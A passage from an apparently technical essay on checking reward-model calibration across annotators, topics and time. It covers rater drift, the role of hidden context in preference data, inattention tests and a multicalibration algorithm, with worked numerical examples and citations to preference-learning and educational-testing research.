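Thies and colleagues also ranked the models by ECE and compared this ranking with the models' rankings in each category. The correlation was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. They suggest that focus and safety responses can be partly right, which lets a model's confidence follow response quality more closely. In maths or precise instruction following, a small mistake can make the whole response wrong.

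These correlations do not measure calibration within each category, because the ECE pools all five categories. Category size may also have affected the correlations, since a category with more prompts, such as focus with 495, contributes more to the pooled ECE and gives a less noisy accuracy ranking.

A separate ECE for each category still would not show disagreement between people, because the benchmark's outcomes are correct answers instead of human choices. If 80% of annotators prefer the correct response in every pair, a reward model that gives that response a probability of 0.8 is calibrated to their choices. The same model looks underconfident by 0.2 when it is scored against an answer key, much like the oracle that Baan and colleagues tested against majority labels.

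## Checks over time

A reward model can be calibrated for every annotator and topic over a whole dataset and still be miscalibrated in every week of it, because annotators' choices can change during data collection. The developer may rewrite the instructions, the data vendor may replace some of the annotators, or an annotator's standards may shift with practice or fatigue. Any of these can change which of the same two responses is chosen, and a reward model that doesn't receive the date cannot account for the change.

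The comparisons change too. Developers replace the language models that write the responses, and people's prompts change with current events. Kirk and colleagues report that the timing of PRISM affected its topics, which include Christmas celebrations and the Israel–Palestine conflict. A reward model may handle these changes correctly because they appear in the text it scores.

### A change in the guidelines

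Suppose annotators make 400 comparisons a week for ten weeks, each between a more cautious response and a less cautious one. In the first five weeks, they choose the more cautious response half the time. They then get new guidelines that put more weight on safety, and that share rises to 0.7. A reward model trained on all ten weeks gives the more cautious response a 0.6 probability of being chosen in every week. The table lists the more cautious response first in each pair.

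| | Weeks 1–5 | Weeks 6–10 | All ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious response chosen | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Mean residual | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 0 | 2.09 | 1 |
| Z for one week | −4.1 | 4.1 | – |

The overall residual is zero, but the standard error of a weekly mean is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 0.024, so each week's mean residual is about four standard errors from zero. The order of the responses also matters, because if the model favoured the cautious response in only half of the pairs, listing the model's favoured response first could make the errors cancel within each week.

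The simplest plot shows the mean residual for each week, with a band of two standard errors around zero. Over a year, two or three weeks would fall outside the band by chance. A plot of the cumulative sum of residuals makes lasting errors easier to see. In the example, the sum falls by 40 a week to −200, then climbs back to zero, and the bottom of the V marks the date of the new guidelines. If the model were right throughout, there would be only a 5% chance of the sum ever straying more than about 70 from zero during the 4,000 comparisons. A steady rise from 0.5 to 0.7 over the ten weeks would instead give a rounded trough about 100 deep. These calculations assume that comparisons are independent, which may not be true if something affects all the choices in a week.

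Dates are too coarse to reveal changes within a single sitting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during annotation distort preference labels. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) provides direct evidence from image labelling. Each annotator classified 200 pictures in sequence, and 18 annotators' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves. Some of the 18 also failed attention checks. If the developer of a preference dataset recorded each label's position in the session, an analyst could plot residuals by position.

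### Training on earlier data and testing on later data

A random split hides the guideline change, because the training and test sets both contain comparisons from before and after it. If the developer trains only on weeks 1–5, the model learns a probability of 0.5, and its mean residual on weeks 6–10 is 0.2. The developer should also hold out some comparisons from the first five weeks, to help distinguish a real change from overfitting. If the model fits those comparisons but not the later ones, the data probably did change. If it fits neither, it may simply be overfitted.

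In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) trained a Bradley–Terry model on each person's choices from one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. The researchers focused on 153 participants who were less consistent than most, both in their answers to repeated questions and in the models fitted to their sessions. For this group, the models' error rate rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of four settings. It rose less for the other participants.

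Raj ran a time-ordered test of PEBS, which fits a shrunken line to each rater's PRISM ratings. Lines fitted to the earliest 80% of ratings remained useful for the rest, reducing the error by 7.55% compared with one common line. The reduction was 8.58% under random splits, but the 95% confidence interval for the time-ordered result runs from 6.82% to 8.71%, so the difference could be due to chance.

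This is only weak evidence that raters are stable. Kirk and colleagues collected all of PRISM within about a month, and a participant's first and last ratings may have been much closer together. The test also compares individual lines with a common line, so a drift shared by all raters would increase both errors and might barely change the gain. Most of the gain came from raters' offsets, which cancel when someone compares two responses. A rater could, for example, keep the same offset but start to prefer shorter answers.

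### New raters or changed raters

In the guideline example, the share choosing the cautious response rose from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose newcomers made half of the later comparisons. If the returning raters' share also rose from 0.5 to 0.7, then their own choices changed. But the overall share would also reach 0.7 if the returning raters stayed at 0.5 and the newcomers' share was 0.9, in which case only the pool changed.

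An analyst can distinguish these cases by comparing each rater's residuals across the two periods, using only raters present in both. But returning raters may not be typical. If the vendor dismissed people who ignored the new guidelines, those who remained might have changed more than the original pool would have.

Returning raters may also see different kinds of pairs in the second period. Residuals account for this only if the model is right about both kinds, so showing raters some old pairs again is safer. Keswani and colleagues repeated six comparisons twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often on comparisons with more trade-offs. That figure combines repeats within and across sessions, so it doesn't separate wavering from lasting change.

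Comparing the two kinds of repeat would separate them. Suppose a rater chooses the first response in a pair with probability q₁ in one period and q₂ in another. If each answer is independent, two answers from different periods disagree with probability q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁). Two answers from the same period disagree, averaged over the periods, with probability q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂). The difference is

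(q₁ − q₂)²

If the probability moves from 0.5 to 0.7, the two rates of disagreement are 0.50 and 0.46. Detecting this 0.04 difference with 80% probability would take about 2,400 repeats of each kind. Comparing the shares of 0.5 and 0.7 directly would take only about 90 comparisons per period, but that method fails if raters move in opposite directions on different pairs.

### Rater drift in educational testing

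Testing organisations call a change in scoring standards "rater drift". Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted towards the mean. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* describes a Rasch model in which each rater's severity can change over time.

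Scoring the same work at different times shows whether a change in scores comes from the scoring or from the students. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners scored recorded performances in clinical exams. They gave the same recordings scores 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw them late in the sequence rather than early.

The effects of drift on final results can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found fairly stable scoring in mathematics, scoring that grew slightly harsher on short English answers, and mixed results on essays. The estimated cumulative effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

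Much of this research concerns severity, or how harshly a rater scores, which cancels out when the same rater compares two pieces of work. A rater's choices drift only if something else changes, such as their consistency or the weight they give to caution relative to detail. The methods for rescoring old work still apply, as does the need to select that work carefully.

In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a December 2025 report from the testing organisation ETS, Donoghue and Sgammato examined what happens when testers choose old papers for rescoring by their original scores. Testers may want equal numbers of papers with each score, for example, to check how raters handle rare scores. The usual paired test treats the original scores as random, even though the selection fixed how many papers have each score. In the report's example, the same scoring behaviour appears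 as no drift, greater leniency or greater strictness, depending only on how the papers were selected.

Preference data have the same problem. Suppose annotators choose the cautious response in any pair with probability 0.6, both originally and now, so there is no drift. The table shows the average result a developer would get from collecting new judgements of old pairs.

| Old pairs selected | Cautious response chosen originally | Chosen now | Apparent change |
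|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the original choices | 60% | 60% | None |
| Equal numbers of each original choice | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Only pairs where it was chosen | 100% | 60% | −40 points |

Donoghue and Sgammato's solution needs some second scores from the original period. It groups papers by first score, compares the original second scores with the new ones within each group, then combines the results across groups. In the preference example, 60% of the second judgements in each set would favour the cautious response, whichever response the annotator chose first.

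They tested this on simulated data with 50 to 1,000 papers. The ordinary paired tests worked well with proportional selection but raised far too many false alarms when each original score had the same number of papers. The conditional tests had average false-alarm rates of about 1–2% under every selection method, below the intended 5%, and still detected real drift in more than 75% of cases on average.

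An earlier ETS report, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022), found that selecting papers by their old scores also distorts the rate of exact agreement between old and new scores. Reweighting the papers corrects the average but does not guarantee correct significance tests. Developers who lack second judgements from the original period can avoid the problem by selecting old pairs at random or by their text, not by the recorded choices.

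### Drift on a chatbot comparison platform

Little has been published on drift in the paired choices that developers use to train reward models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used datasets often lack the repeated items or dates needed to study it. The paper reports 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where a participant's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. These cases show that ratings can be inconsistent, but they do not show a trend over time.

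The best evidence of a trend comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare responses from two anonymous language models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts made little difference.

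Both newcomers and returning voters contributed to the rise. Among identifiers seen over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month within each identifier. On first recorded votes, the share was 1.25 points higher for each month later that an identifier first appeared. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some may cover several people.

The choices between responses were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend. The 95% confidence interval includes changes of up to 1.9 points in either direction over 7.4 months. The stronger model's share fell during 2023, but there were far fewer votes then. Because the share is pooled, opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

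One would expect this pattern if voters became more severe without changing which responses they preferred. It can still affect a reward-model check, depending on how the analyst treats votes without a winner. Suppose the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, but the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%. If the analyst counts each vote without a winner as half a win, the stronger model's average result falls from 0.62 to 0.59. The reward model would appear to become more overconfident even though voters' preferences had not changed.

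Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift in "both are bad" votes. For each model, they estimated monthly changes from pairs that excluded it, then subtracted those changes from its own results. Across 18 models, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Allowing for events that affect all votes in the same week more than doubled the standard error of their main estimate, so weekly residuals in preference data may vary more than the simple formula implies.

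A changing mix of language models can produce apparent drift even if the voters stay the same. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that Arena voters distinguished between versions of the same model more decisively than Bradley–Terry scores predicted. A score gap between two versions was effectively 1.37 times as large as the same gap between unrelated models, which turns a predicted 70% win probability into 76%. The multiplier was still 1.36 when the researchers scored each model separately each week, so changes in the models' scores over time do not explain it.

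Reward models might have a similar problem if early batches compare responses from different language models and later batches compare two responses from the same model. Bakshi and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, because a reward model scores individual responses and Arena scores whole models. An analyst can test it by calculating the calibration slope by date for each kind of pair.

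A change in the mix of prompts can also make Bradley–Terry rankings unreliable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed this by simulating a platform where the mix shifted after some models had retired, leaving those models with scores based on the old prompts.

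## Whether miscalibration shows hidden context

A reward model can fail a check on one annotator, category or week because something outside its inputs shaped those choices. Chance, a weakness in the model or careless answers can also cause a failure. To conclude that hidden context is responsible, an analyst has to establish five things about the gap between a group's predicted and observed choices:

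1. It is larger than chance would produce.
2. It does not come from errors the model makes on the prompts this group judged, whoever judges them.
3. It is not part of a general overconfidence or underconfidence.
4. It does not come from inattention.
5. It recurs in new choices by the same group.

### Chance

The cutoff for Z has to account for every group the analyst tested. Someone who checks 200 raters, 20 topics and 50 weeks has tested 270 groups and needs a cutoff of about ±3.75 to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

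Repeated pairs make Z look more significant than it is. If a rater judges 40 pairs five times each and never changes an answer, the dataset contains 200 choices but only 40 independent ones. The standard deviation of the sum of residuals is then √5, or about 2.2, times the value used in the formula for Z, so a calculated Z of −3.5 should be about −1.6. The analyst can correct this by adding up the residuals for each pair and estimating the variance from those 40 sums. The same method works when several comparisons come from one conversation.

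### Errors on the prompts a group judged

A typical rater can show a gap simply because they ask about subjects on which the model is miscalibrated, as in the earlier abortion example. Suppose a model always gives the favourite a probability of 0.8, which is right except on legal prompts, where every rater chooses the favourite only 60% of the time. A rater who asks about law in half of 200 comparisons will have a mean residual of about −0.10, which is 3.5 standard errors below zero.

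*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as confounding. A confounder is a variable that affects both the treatment people receive and its outcome. Here the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is which response the rater chooses. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive responses full of jargon, and also like detailed responses more than other users do. Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the person requires overlap, which means that every kind of rater has some chance of seeing every kind of text.

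Researchers simulated a loss of overlap between prompt types and rating criteria, using a version of HH-RLHF in which every pair has labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Each simulated rater applied one of these two criteria. The researchers varied the share of comparisons in which the prompt type matched the criterion from 50% to 100%, and trained three reward model designs that took the criterion as an input.

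| Accuracy of the most robust design | Half of training prompts match | All training prompts match |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts that match the criterion | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| Test prompts that do not match | 63.7% | 53.5% |

Recording the criterion was not enough, because with perfect matching the training data contained no harmlessness judgements of ordinary requests and no helpfulness judgements of harmful ones. A test set with only matching prompts would not have revealed the failure. The labels for mismatched prompts were synthetic, but poor labels explain little of the drop, since the result with the same kind of labels was 63.7% when the training data had overlap.

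Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random assignment of texts to raters the gold standard. If a developer assigned the legal prompts to raters at random, the model's error on those prompts would lower every rater's mean residual by about the same amount.

An even stricter test compares raters on the same pairs. For each pair, the analyst records the rater's choice as 1 if they chose the first response and 0 otherwise, then subtracts the share of other raters who chose the first response. This calculation doesn't use the model's probability, so an error in that probability cannot create a gap. The analyst must still order the responses in each pair by something related to the suspected difference, such as putting the longer response first. With nine other raters per pair, the variance of the difference is only one-ninth larger than that of the rater's choice alone. The shared prompts in Zhang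 and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset allow this comparison. Without shared pairs, the analyst can only compare raters on similar prompts and must assume that the model's errors are similar across them.

### Overconfidence shared by everyone

A model whose margins are all twice as large as they should be will produce different gaps for raters with identical preferences if they see pairs with different margins. For example, suppose two such raters each make 100 comparisons. The first sees pairs with a margin of 2, where the model predicts 0.88 and the true rate is 0.73. The second sees pairs with a margin of 0.5, where the model predicts 0.62 and the true rate is 0.56. The expected Z is −4.6 for the first rater and −1.2 for the second, so an analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that only the first has unusual tastes.

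Recalibrating the whole model first removes both gaps. Scaling all margins by one factor is enough in this example, but if the pooled calibration curve bends, the analyst should fit a more flexible correction, such as histogram binning. Otherwise, raters who see mostly large margins may still appear to differ from the rest.

After this step, each gap is relative to the pool. If hurried raters made 90% of the comparisons, the correction would shrink the margins to fit their choices, and the model would then look underconfident about the careful minority. The check would correctly show that the groups differ, but not which group had answered carefully.

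### Inattention

An inattentive rater and a careful rater with different tastes both choose the model's higher-scored response less often than predicted. The table compares four invented raters. In every pair, the model gives the higher-scored response a 0.8 probability of being chosen. A quarter of the prompts are medical, and the higher-scored response is the longer one half the time. Each answer is drawn independently from the rater's own probabilities.

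| Rater | Favourite chosen, all prompts | Medical prompts | Other prompts | Longer response chosen | Same answer on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the predictions | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Answers half the pairs at random | 65% | 65% | 65% | 50% | 55% |
| Strongly prefers short responses | 66% | 66% | 66% | 19% | 74% |
| Reverses the model's preference on medical prompts | 65% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 68% |

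The last three raters have almost the same overall agreement rate with the model, so their calibration slopes would be similar too. Inattention weakens agreement everywhere, while a different taste shifts choices along a feature or reverses them in one category. Random answers cannot push the rate below 50%, so inattention cannot explain a rate of 20% on medical prompts, although a misread instruction could.

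The length column can mislead if the model itself favours long responses. Suppose the favourite is the longer response in 80 of 100 pairs and has a predicted probability of 0.75 in all of them. The model then predicts that the rater will choose the longer response 65 times. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair will choose it about 50 times, which gives a Z of −3.5 and looks like a taste for short answers. A logistic regression with two terms avoids this mistake:

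log odds of choosing the first response = b × m + c × d

Here m is the margin and d is the difference in length. For the coin tosser, b and c are both about 0. For the rater in the table who prefers short responses, b is 1 and c is negative.

Raters' attention can also vary by category. A rater might read short questions carefully but skim long code. Repeating pairs helps detect this, because a careless rater often gives a different answer the second time. The developer should swap the two sides at random when repeating a pair, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left will appear perfectly consistent.

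Research on crowdsourced labels draws a similar distinction. Han and colleagues call a rater "spammy" if their ratings do not depend on the item, and "adversarial" if their ratings are wrong more often than right. Their model rules out adversarial raters. This is sensible for diagnosing tooth decay, where each X-ray has a correct answer, but not for matters of taste.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not fully explain inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, the same person's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One annotator rated one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and another version 0.

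They also found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average, and they treat this as evidence against ordinary noise. This evidence is weaker because random answers pull an average toward the middle of the scale. If careful annotators rate most prompts above 50, careless ones will look more lenient even if their views are not.

### Recurrence in new choices

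Something temporary, such as a rater's bad mood one afternoon, could produce a gap that passes all the tests so far. To rule this out, the analyst uses half of each rater's choices to estimate that rater's deviation, then checks whether it predicts the deviation in the other half. The halves should contain different prompts. Splitting by date is safer than splitting at random, which would put choices from the bad afternoon in both halves.

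The correlation between the halves may be modest even when the differences between raters are real. Suppose raters' true rates of choosing a favourite vary around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 100 comparisons per rater, the expected correlation is 0.37, and with 500 it is 0.75. If the dataset has 200 raters, even 0.37 is about five standard errors from zero. Raj's time-ordered test on PRISM is a version of this check that uses ratings instead of choices.

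The comparison on shared pairs is still needed even when a rater's calibration gap recurs. A rater who keeps asking about law will repeatedly encounter the model's weakness on legal prompts, so the gap will recur even if the rater is typical.

A developer can also ask people to judge the same pair again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot separate lasting disagreement from noise, or from cases where nobody sees a difference but the interface requires a choice.

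Repeats measure the lasting part. Let q be a rater's probability of choosing the first response. Then

disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves = 2 × Var(q)

In the earlier example, 70% of raters choose A with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.2. Two random raters disagree 43% of the time, while a rater who judges the pair twice gives a different second answer 22% of the time. Repeated judgments cannot show whether raters see no difference between the responses, but an option to abstain can. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the proofs, so it is still unknown how much of the disagreement in real preference data comes from lasting differences between raters.

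*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result about the variance across raters in how strongly they prefer one response over another. No method that minimises an average loss, as reward-model training does, can reliably estimate this variance from anonymous choices. Pairs of choices from the same person are enough to estimate it.

The formula for repeats assumes that each answer is a fresh judgement. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem to have firmer preferences than they do, so the developer should wait a while before asking again.

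### What the five tests establish

If a gap passes all five tests, then for at least some prompts and responses x and some group g,

P(Y = 1 | x, g) ≠ P(Y = 1 | x)

Knowing the group improves the prediction even for someone who already knows everything in the text, so the model's inputs are missing some influence associated with the group.

The tests do not identify which hidden context influenced the ratings. If raters from two vendors differ, the cause could be their values, instructions, pay or screen sizes. To narrow this down, the developer could give a random half of each vendor's raters the other vendor's instructions and check whether the difference depends on the instructions or the vendor.

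The tests also don't show that raters fall into distinct types. Suppose half the raters choose the longer response 60% of the time and the other half 80%. The probability that a randomly chosen rater picks the longer response in all four pairs is then 0.2696. If raters' rates instead follow a bell curve with the same mean (70%) and standard deviation (10 points), the probability is 0.2698. Distinguishing the two cases would take many more choices from each rater.

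Analysts sometimes fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, with separate scores for each type of rater. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), showing that the data determine the scores is harder for a mixture than for a single model. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies when the scores of two types can be recovered from pooled comparisons, but assumes that there are exactly two. Fitting two types will produce two sets of scores even if raters' preferences vary along a bell curve rather than falling into two groups.

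### When noise counts as hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues count noise as hidden context, which makes this argument's conclusion almost trivial. In their formal model, the hidden variable fully determines every choice except ties, so if people choose one response 70% of the time, hidden context must be present. A perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.7 would show this just as well as a miscalibrated one, without any subgroup checks.

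One of the paper's theorems shows why different kinds of hidden context should be treated separately. Suppose the hidden variable adds independent noise to the value of every response, drawn from the same distribution each time. Under a mild condition on that distribution, the reward model ranks responses in the same order as their average values. The theorem doesn't cover hidden income in the college admissions example, where the reward model ranks the responses in the wrong order.

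The conclusion becomes informative if hidden context is defined more narrowly, as a variable that recurs, that a developer could in principle record, and that changes how likely people are to choose a given response. The five tests are meant to detect such variables, but only those associated with the groups the analyst checks.

### Raters who switch criteria at random

Some hidden context meets the narrower definition but still leaves the model calibrated for every group. For example, all raters might judge by either helpfulness or caution, picking one with equal probability before each judgement. When one response is more helpful and the other more cautious, they choose the helpful one 90% of the time under the first criterion and 30% under the second. Every rater therefore chooses it 60% of the time. A model that predicts 0.6 is calibrated for every rater, topic and week, although the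 hidden criterion changes the rate by 60 percentage points.

Repeated pairs do not help detect hidden context. Two answers to the same pair disagree 48% of the time whether they come from the same rater or from different raters, so the measure of lasting disagreement is zero.

An analyst can infer the criterion from the choices only if a rater applies it to more than one comparison before switching. A rater who judges two such pairs by the same criterion chooses the helpful response both times with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.45, compared with 0.6² = 0.36 for independent choices. The analyst could look for this correlation between consecutive judgements, or within a ranking of several responses. If raters pick a criterion independently for each comparison, their choices are indistinguishable from noise, and the developer would have to ask for their reasons, which Kobalczyk and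 van der Schaar recommend collecting alongside preferences.

### One rater for a whole language

The opposite problem arises when a gap passes most of the tests but has no clear cause. Suppose one rater judges all 300 Swahili comparisons in a dataset. The model gives the response it favours a probability of 0.75 each time, but the rater chooses that response only 171 times, or 57%. Z is −7.2, far beyond what chance would explain. The gap remains after the analyst recalibrates the whole model, and it appears in both halves when the analyst splits the rater's choices in two. The cause may still be that the model reads Swahili poorly.

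This worry is realistic. *mR3* (2025), which introduces a family of multilingual reward models, notes that existing ones still perform worse in other languages than in English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) examines how reward models' average scores vary with the language of the text, but a higher average for one language would not explain the performance gap, because it cancels when both responses are in that language. The gap would be explained if the model processed the text poorly, because the score margins would then have little to do with what the responses say.

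When one rater labels all the Swahili comparisons and no others, the data can't separate that rater's tastes from features of the language. The prompt already identifies the rater, so a good enough model could learn the tastes as if they were features of Swahili, and its predictions would be calibrated. The tastes would become hidden context only if a second rater also labeled Swahili comparisons.

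Having a second person judge 100 of the same pairs would help a great deal. If the new rater chooses the model's favourite in about 75% of them, the first rater is probably unusual. If both raters often reject the favourite and usually agree with each other, the text contains information that the model missed. If they rarely agree even with each other, the pairs may be closer than the model predicts, or one of the raters may be careless. The developer could also ask the first rater to judge some English pairs, if their English is good enough.

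### Whether recorded choices measure preferences

An omitted influence on choices need not be a difference in what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether recorded responses reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sorted the 44 cases of inconsistent PRISM ratings described earlier into four kinds:

- 25 were non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference but had to answer.
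- 14 were preferences constructed on the spot, which depended on what the person happened to notice.
- 4 were measurement artifacts, such as a misread response.
- 1 was a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the shares cannot be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. Non-attitudes also do little to weaken the five-part argument, because answers with no preference behind them should not produce a taste that recurs on new prompts.

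A greater threat is that annotators may read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer carefully and consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect the difference. The two annotators' choices would pass all five tests. It would be correct to conclude that something is missing from the inputs, but the missing variable would be how each person understood the instructions, and the two might still want the same things from a chatbot.

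An influence that all raters share is even harder to find, because it produces no gap for anyone. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) tested for such influences in an experiment with ten experienced examiners and 40 scripts from a physical education exam for 16-year-olds. Each script was prepared in two versions that differed in one feature that should not affect the mark. Ten scripts varied in handwriting, ten in neatness, ten in spelling and grammar, and ten in whether wrong answers were kept or replaced with blanks. The examiners ranked scripts in packs of four, and each examiner saw only one version of any script.

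| Change to the script | Change in score (log odds) | Equivalent in marks out of 60 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some wrong answers replaced with blanks | −1.04 | −5.2 | 0.026 |
| Handwriting easier to read | +0.93 | +4.7 | 0.054 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | +1.3 | 0.444 |
| Neater appearance | +0.19 | +1.0 | 0.776 |

The wrong answers had earned no marks, so replacing them with blanks should have made no difference. Instead, a script that had been evenly matched with another would win only about 26% of the time after the change. Because four features were tested, the p-value of 0.026 is not conclusive on its own, but an earlier experiment by Bramley had found an effect in the same direction.

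The examiners' infit values ranged from 0.59 to 0.98, all within the conventional limits. Infit could not detect the shared dislike of blanks, because the fitted scores already included it. Likewise, if every rater preferred a confident wrong answer to an honest admission of ignorance, a reward model would learn to predict that preference and could be perfectly calibrated for all of them. The difference between the two answers is visible in the text, so this bias would not be hidden context. To find the bias, a developer would need pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected feature, as in Chambers and Cunningham's experiment.

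## What to change when a check fails

A developer who finds that a reward model is miscalibrated for one group of raters can discard some choices, correct the probabilities, give the model the missing information, or leave the model unchanged and report the problem. The table applies the first three options to the earlier example, in which 70% of raters choose response A over B with probability 0.9 and the other 30% choose it with probability 0.2.

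| | Probability of A, larger group | Probability of A, smaller group | Needs the rater's group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' actual choices | 0.90 | 0.20 | – |
| Original model | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Smaller group removed | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| Separate positive slope for each group | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Group added as an input | 0.90 | 0.20 | Yes |

Only the last change gives the right probability for both groups. A positive slope can shrink the smaller group's margin almost to zero but can't make it negative.

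### Removing judges

On No More Marking, a school can exclude a judge with a high infit and recalculate every score. The platform's help page suggests first checking whether the judge decided too quickly and looking through the individual decisions, because a few slips can raise infit.

In school assessment, there is a strong case for removing judges who apply a different standard, even sincerely, because a student's mark should not depend on which teachers saw the work. Removing careless raters also helps with preference data. If a fifth of the choices are coin tosses and the rest go to the favourite 90% of the time, the pooled rate is 82%, and removing the coin tosses restores it to 90%.

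Infit can be equally high for a careless rater and for a careful one with unusual tastes. In the example above, removing the smaller group raises agreement with the model from 69% to 90%, but only because the people who disagreed are no longer in the data. The average log loss over all the original raters rises from 0.62 to 0.79. A developer who removes raters should therefore test the new model on all of them, including those removed. Direct signs of carelessness, such as failed attention checks or inconsistent answers to repeated pairs, are safer reasons to remove a rater than a high infit.

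*RE-PO* (2025) gives each annotator a reliability weight. On the dataset MultiPref, it identified a reliable majority and a tail of annotators whose choices then counted for less. Language models trained this way did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, and the gain held up with a different judge. This doesn't show that the annotators in the tail were careless, since the judges may just favor different responses than they do.

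### Correcting each group's probabilities

Multiplying a group's margins by its calibration slope corrects the model's confidence about that group. For Ben, whose slope was 0.39, this lowers a prediction of 0.9 to 0.70, which matches his choices. But multiplying by a positive slope never changes which response ranks first, which is why Raj's individual lines left pair accuracy unchanged. The correction would also not account for Ana's preference for longer responses, because her slope is already 1.

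Rescaling the margins matters when a developer uses their size. Suppose a reward model is overconfident about legal prompts and the developer halves its margins there. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving away from the starting model then has twice as much weight relative to the reward on those prompts, so the language model changes less where the reward model was overconfident.

Applying a negative slope reverses every ranking for the group, so a developer who finds one should first check for a different judging criterion or a labelling mistake.

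### The multicalibration algorithm

One slope per group can't correct errors that vary with the size of the prediction, and separate corrections for overlapping groups can conflict. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handles both problems. Applied to a reward model, with the response it originally favoured listed first in each pair, it works as follows:

1. Sort the predicted probabilities into bins.
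2. Pick a group and a bin, and compare the average prediction with the observed rate. Skip combinations with too few comparisons.
3. If the gap is larger than a set tolerance, add it to every prediction in that group and bin, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat with the new predictions until no gap exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose two annotators judge equal numbers of medical and poetry pairs, and the model gives the response it favours in each pair a probability of 0.7. The collection contains four groups, one for each annotator and one for each topic.

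| | Start | After annotator shifts | After topic shifts | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, medicine | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Annotator 1, poetry | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Annotator 2, medicine | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Annotator 2, poetry | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Annotator 1 chooses the favourite in 80% of pairs overall, so the first shift adds 0.1 to all their predictions. Annotator 2 chooses it in 60%, so the second shift subtracts 0.1. The two annotators' medical pairs are now in different bins, so the algorithm can correct them separately. It ends with the right probability for each annotator on each topic, although no group in the collection was defined by both annotator and topic.

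The process has to stop because every shift brings the predictions closer to the true rates. Moving a share β of the predictions by δ lowers the mean squared error by about βδ². In the table, that error falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and then to 0. If every shift covered at least 1% of the comparisons and moved them by at least 0.05, an initial error of 0.02 would allow at most 800 shifts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrating an existing model adds almost nothing to its squared error, and that large changes to its predictions are improvements. The resulting model is more complicated, as Błasiok and colleagues note.

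Sampling error is a greater danger because the bins in later rounds depend on earlier results, so an algorithm that keeps reusing the same choices can start fitting their noise. To limit this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues have the algorithm submit its current average prediction for a group and bin, and give it a noisy estimate of the observed rate only if that average is clearly wrong. A developer with plenty of data could instead use fresh comparisons for each round.

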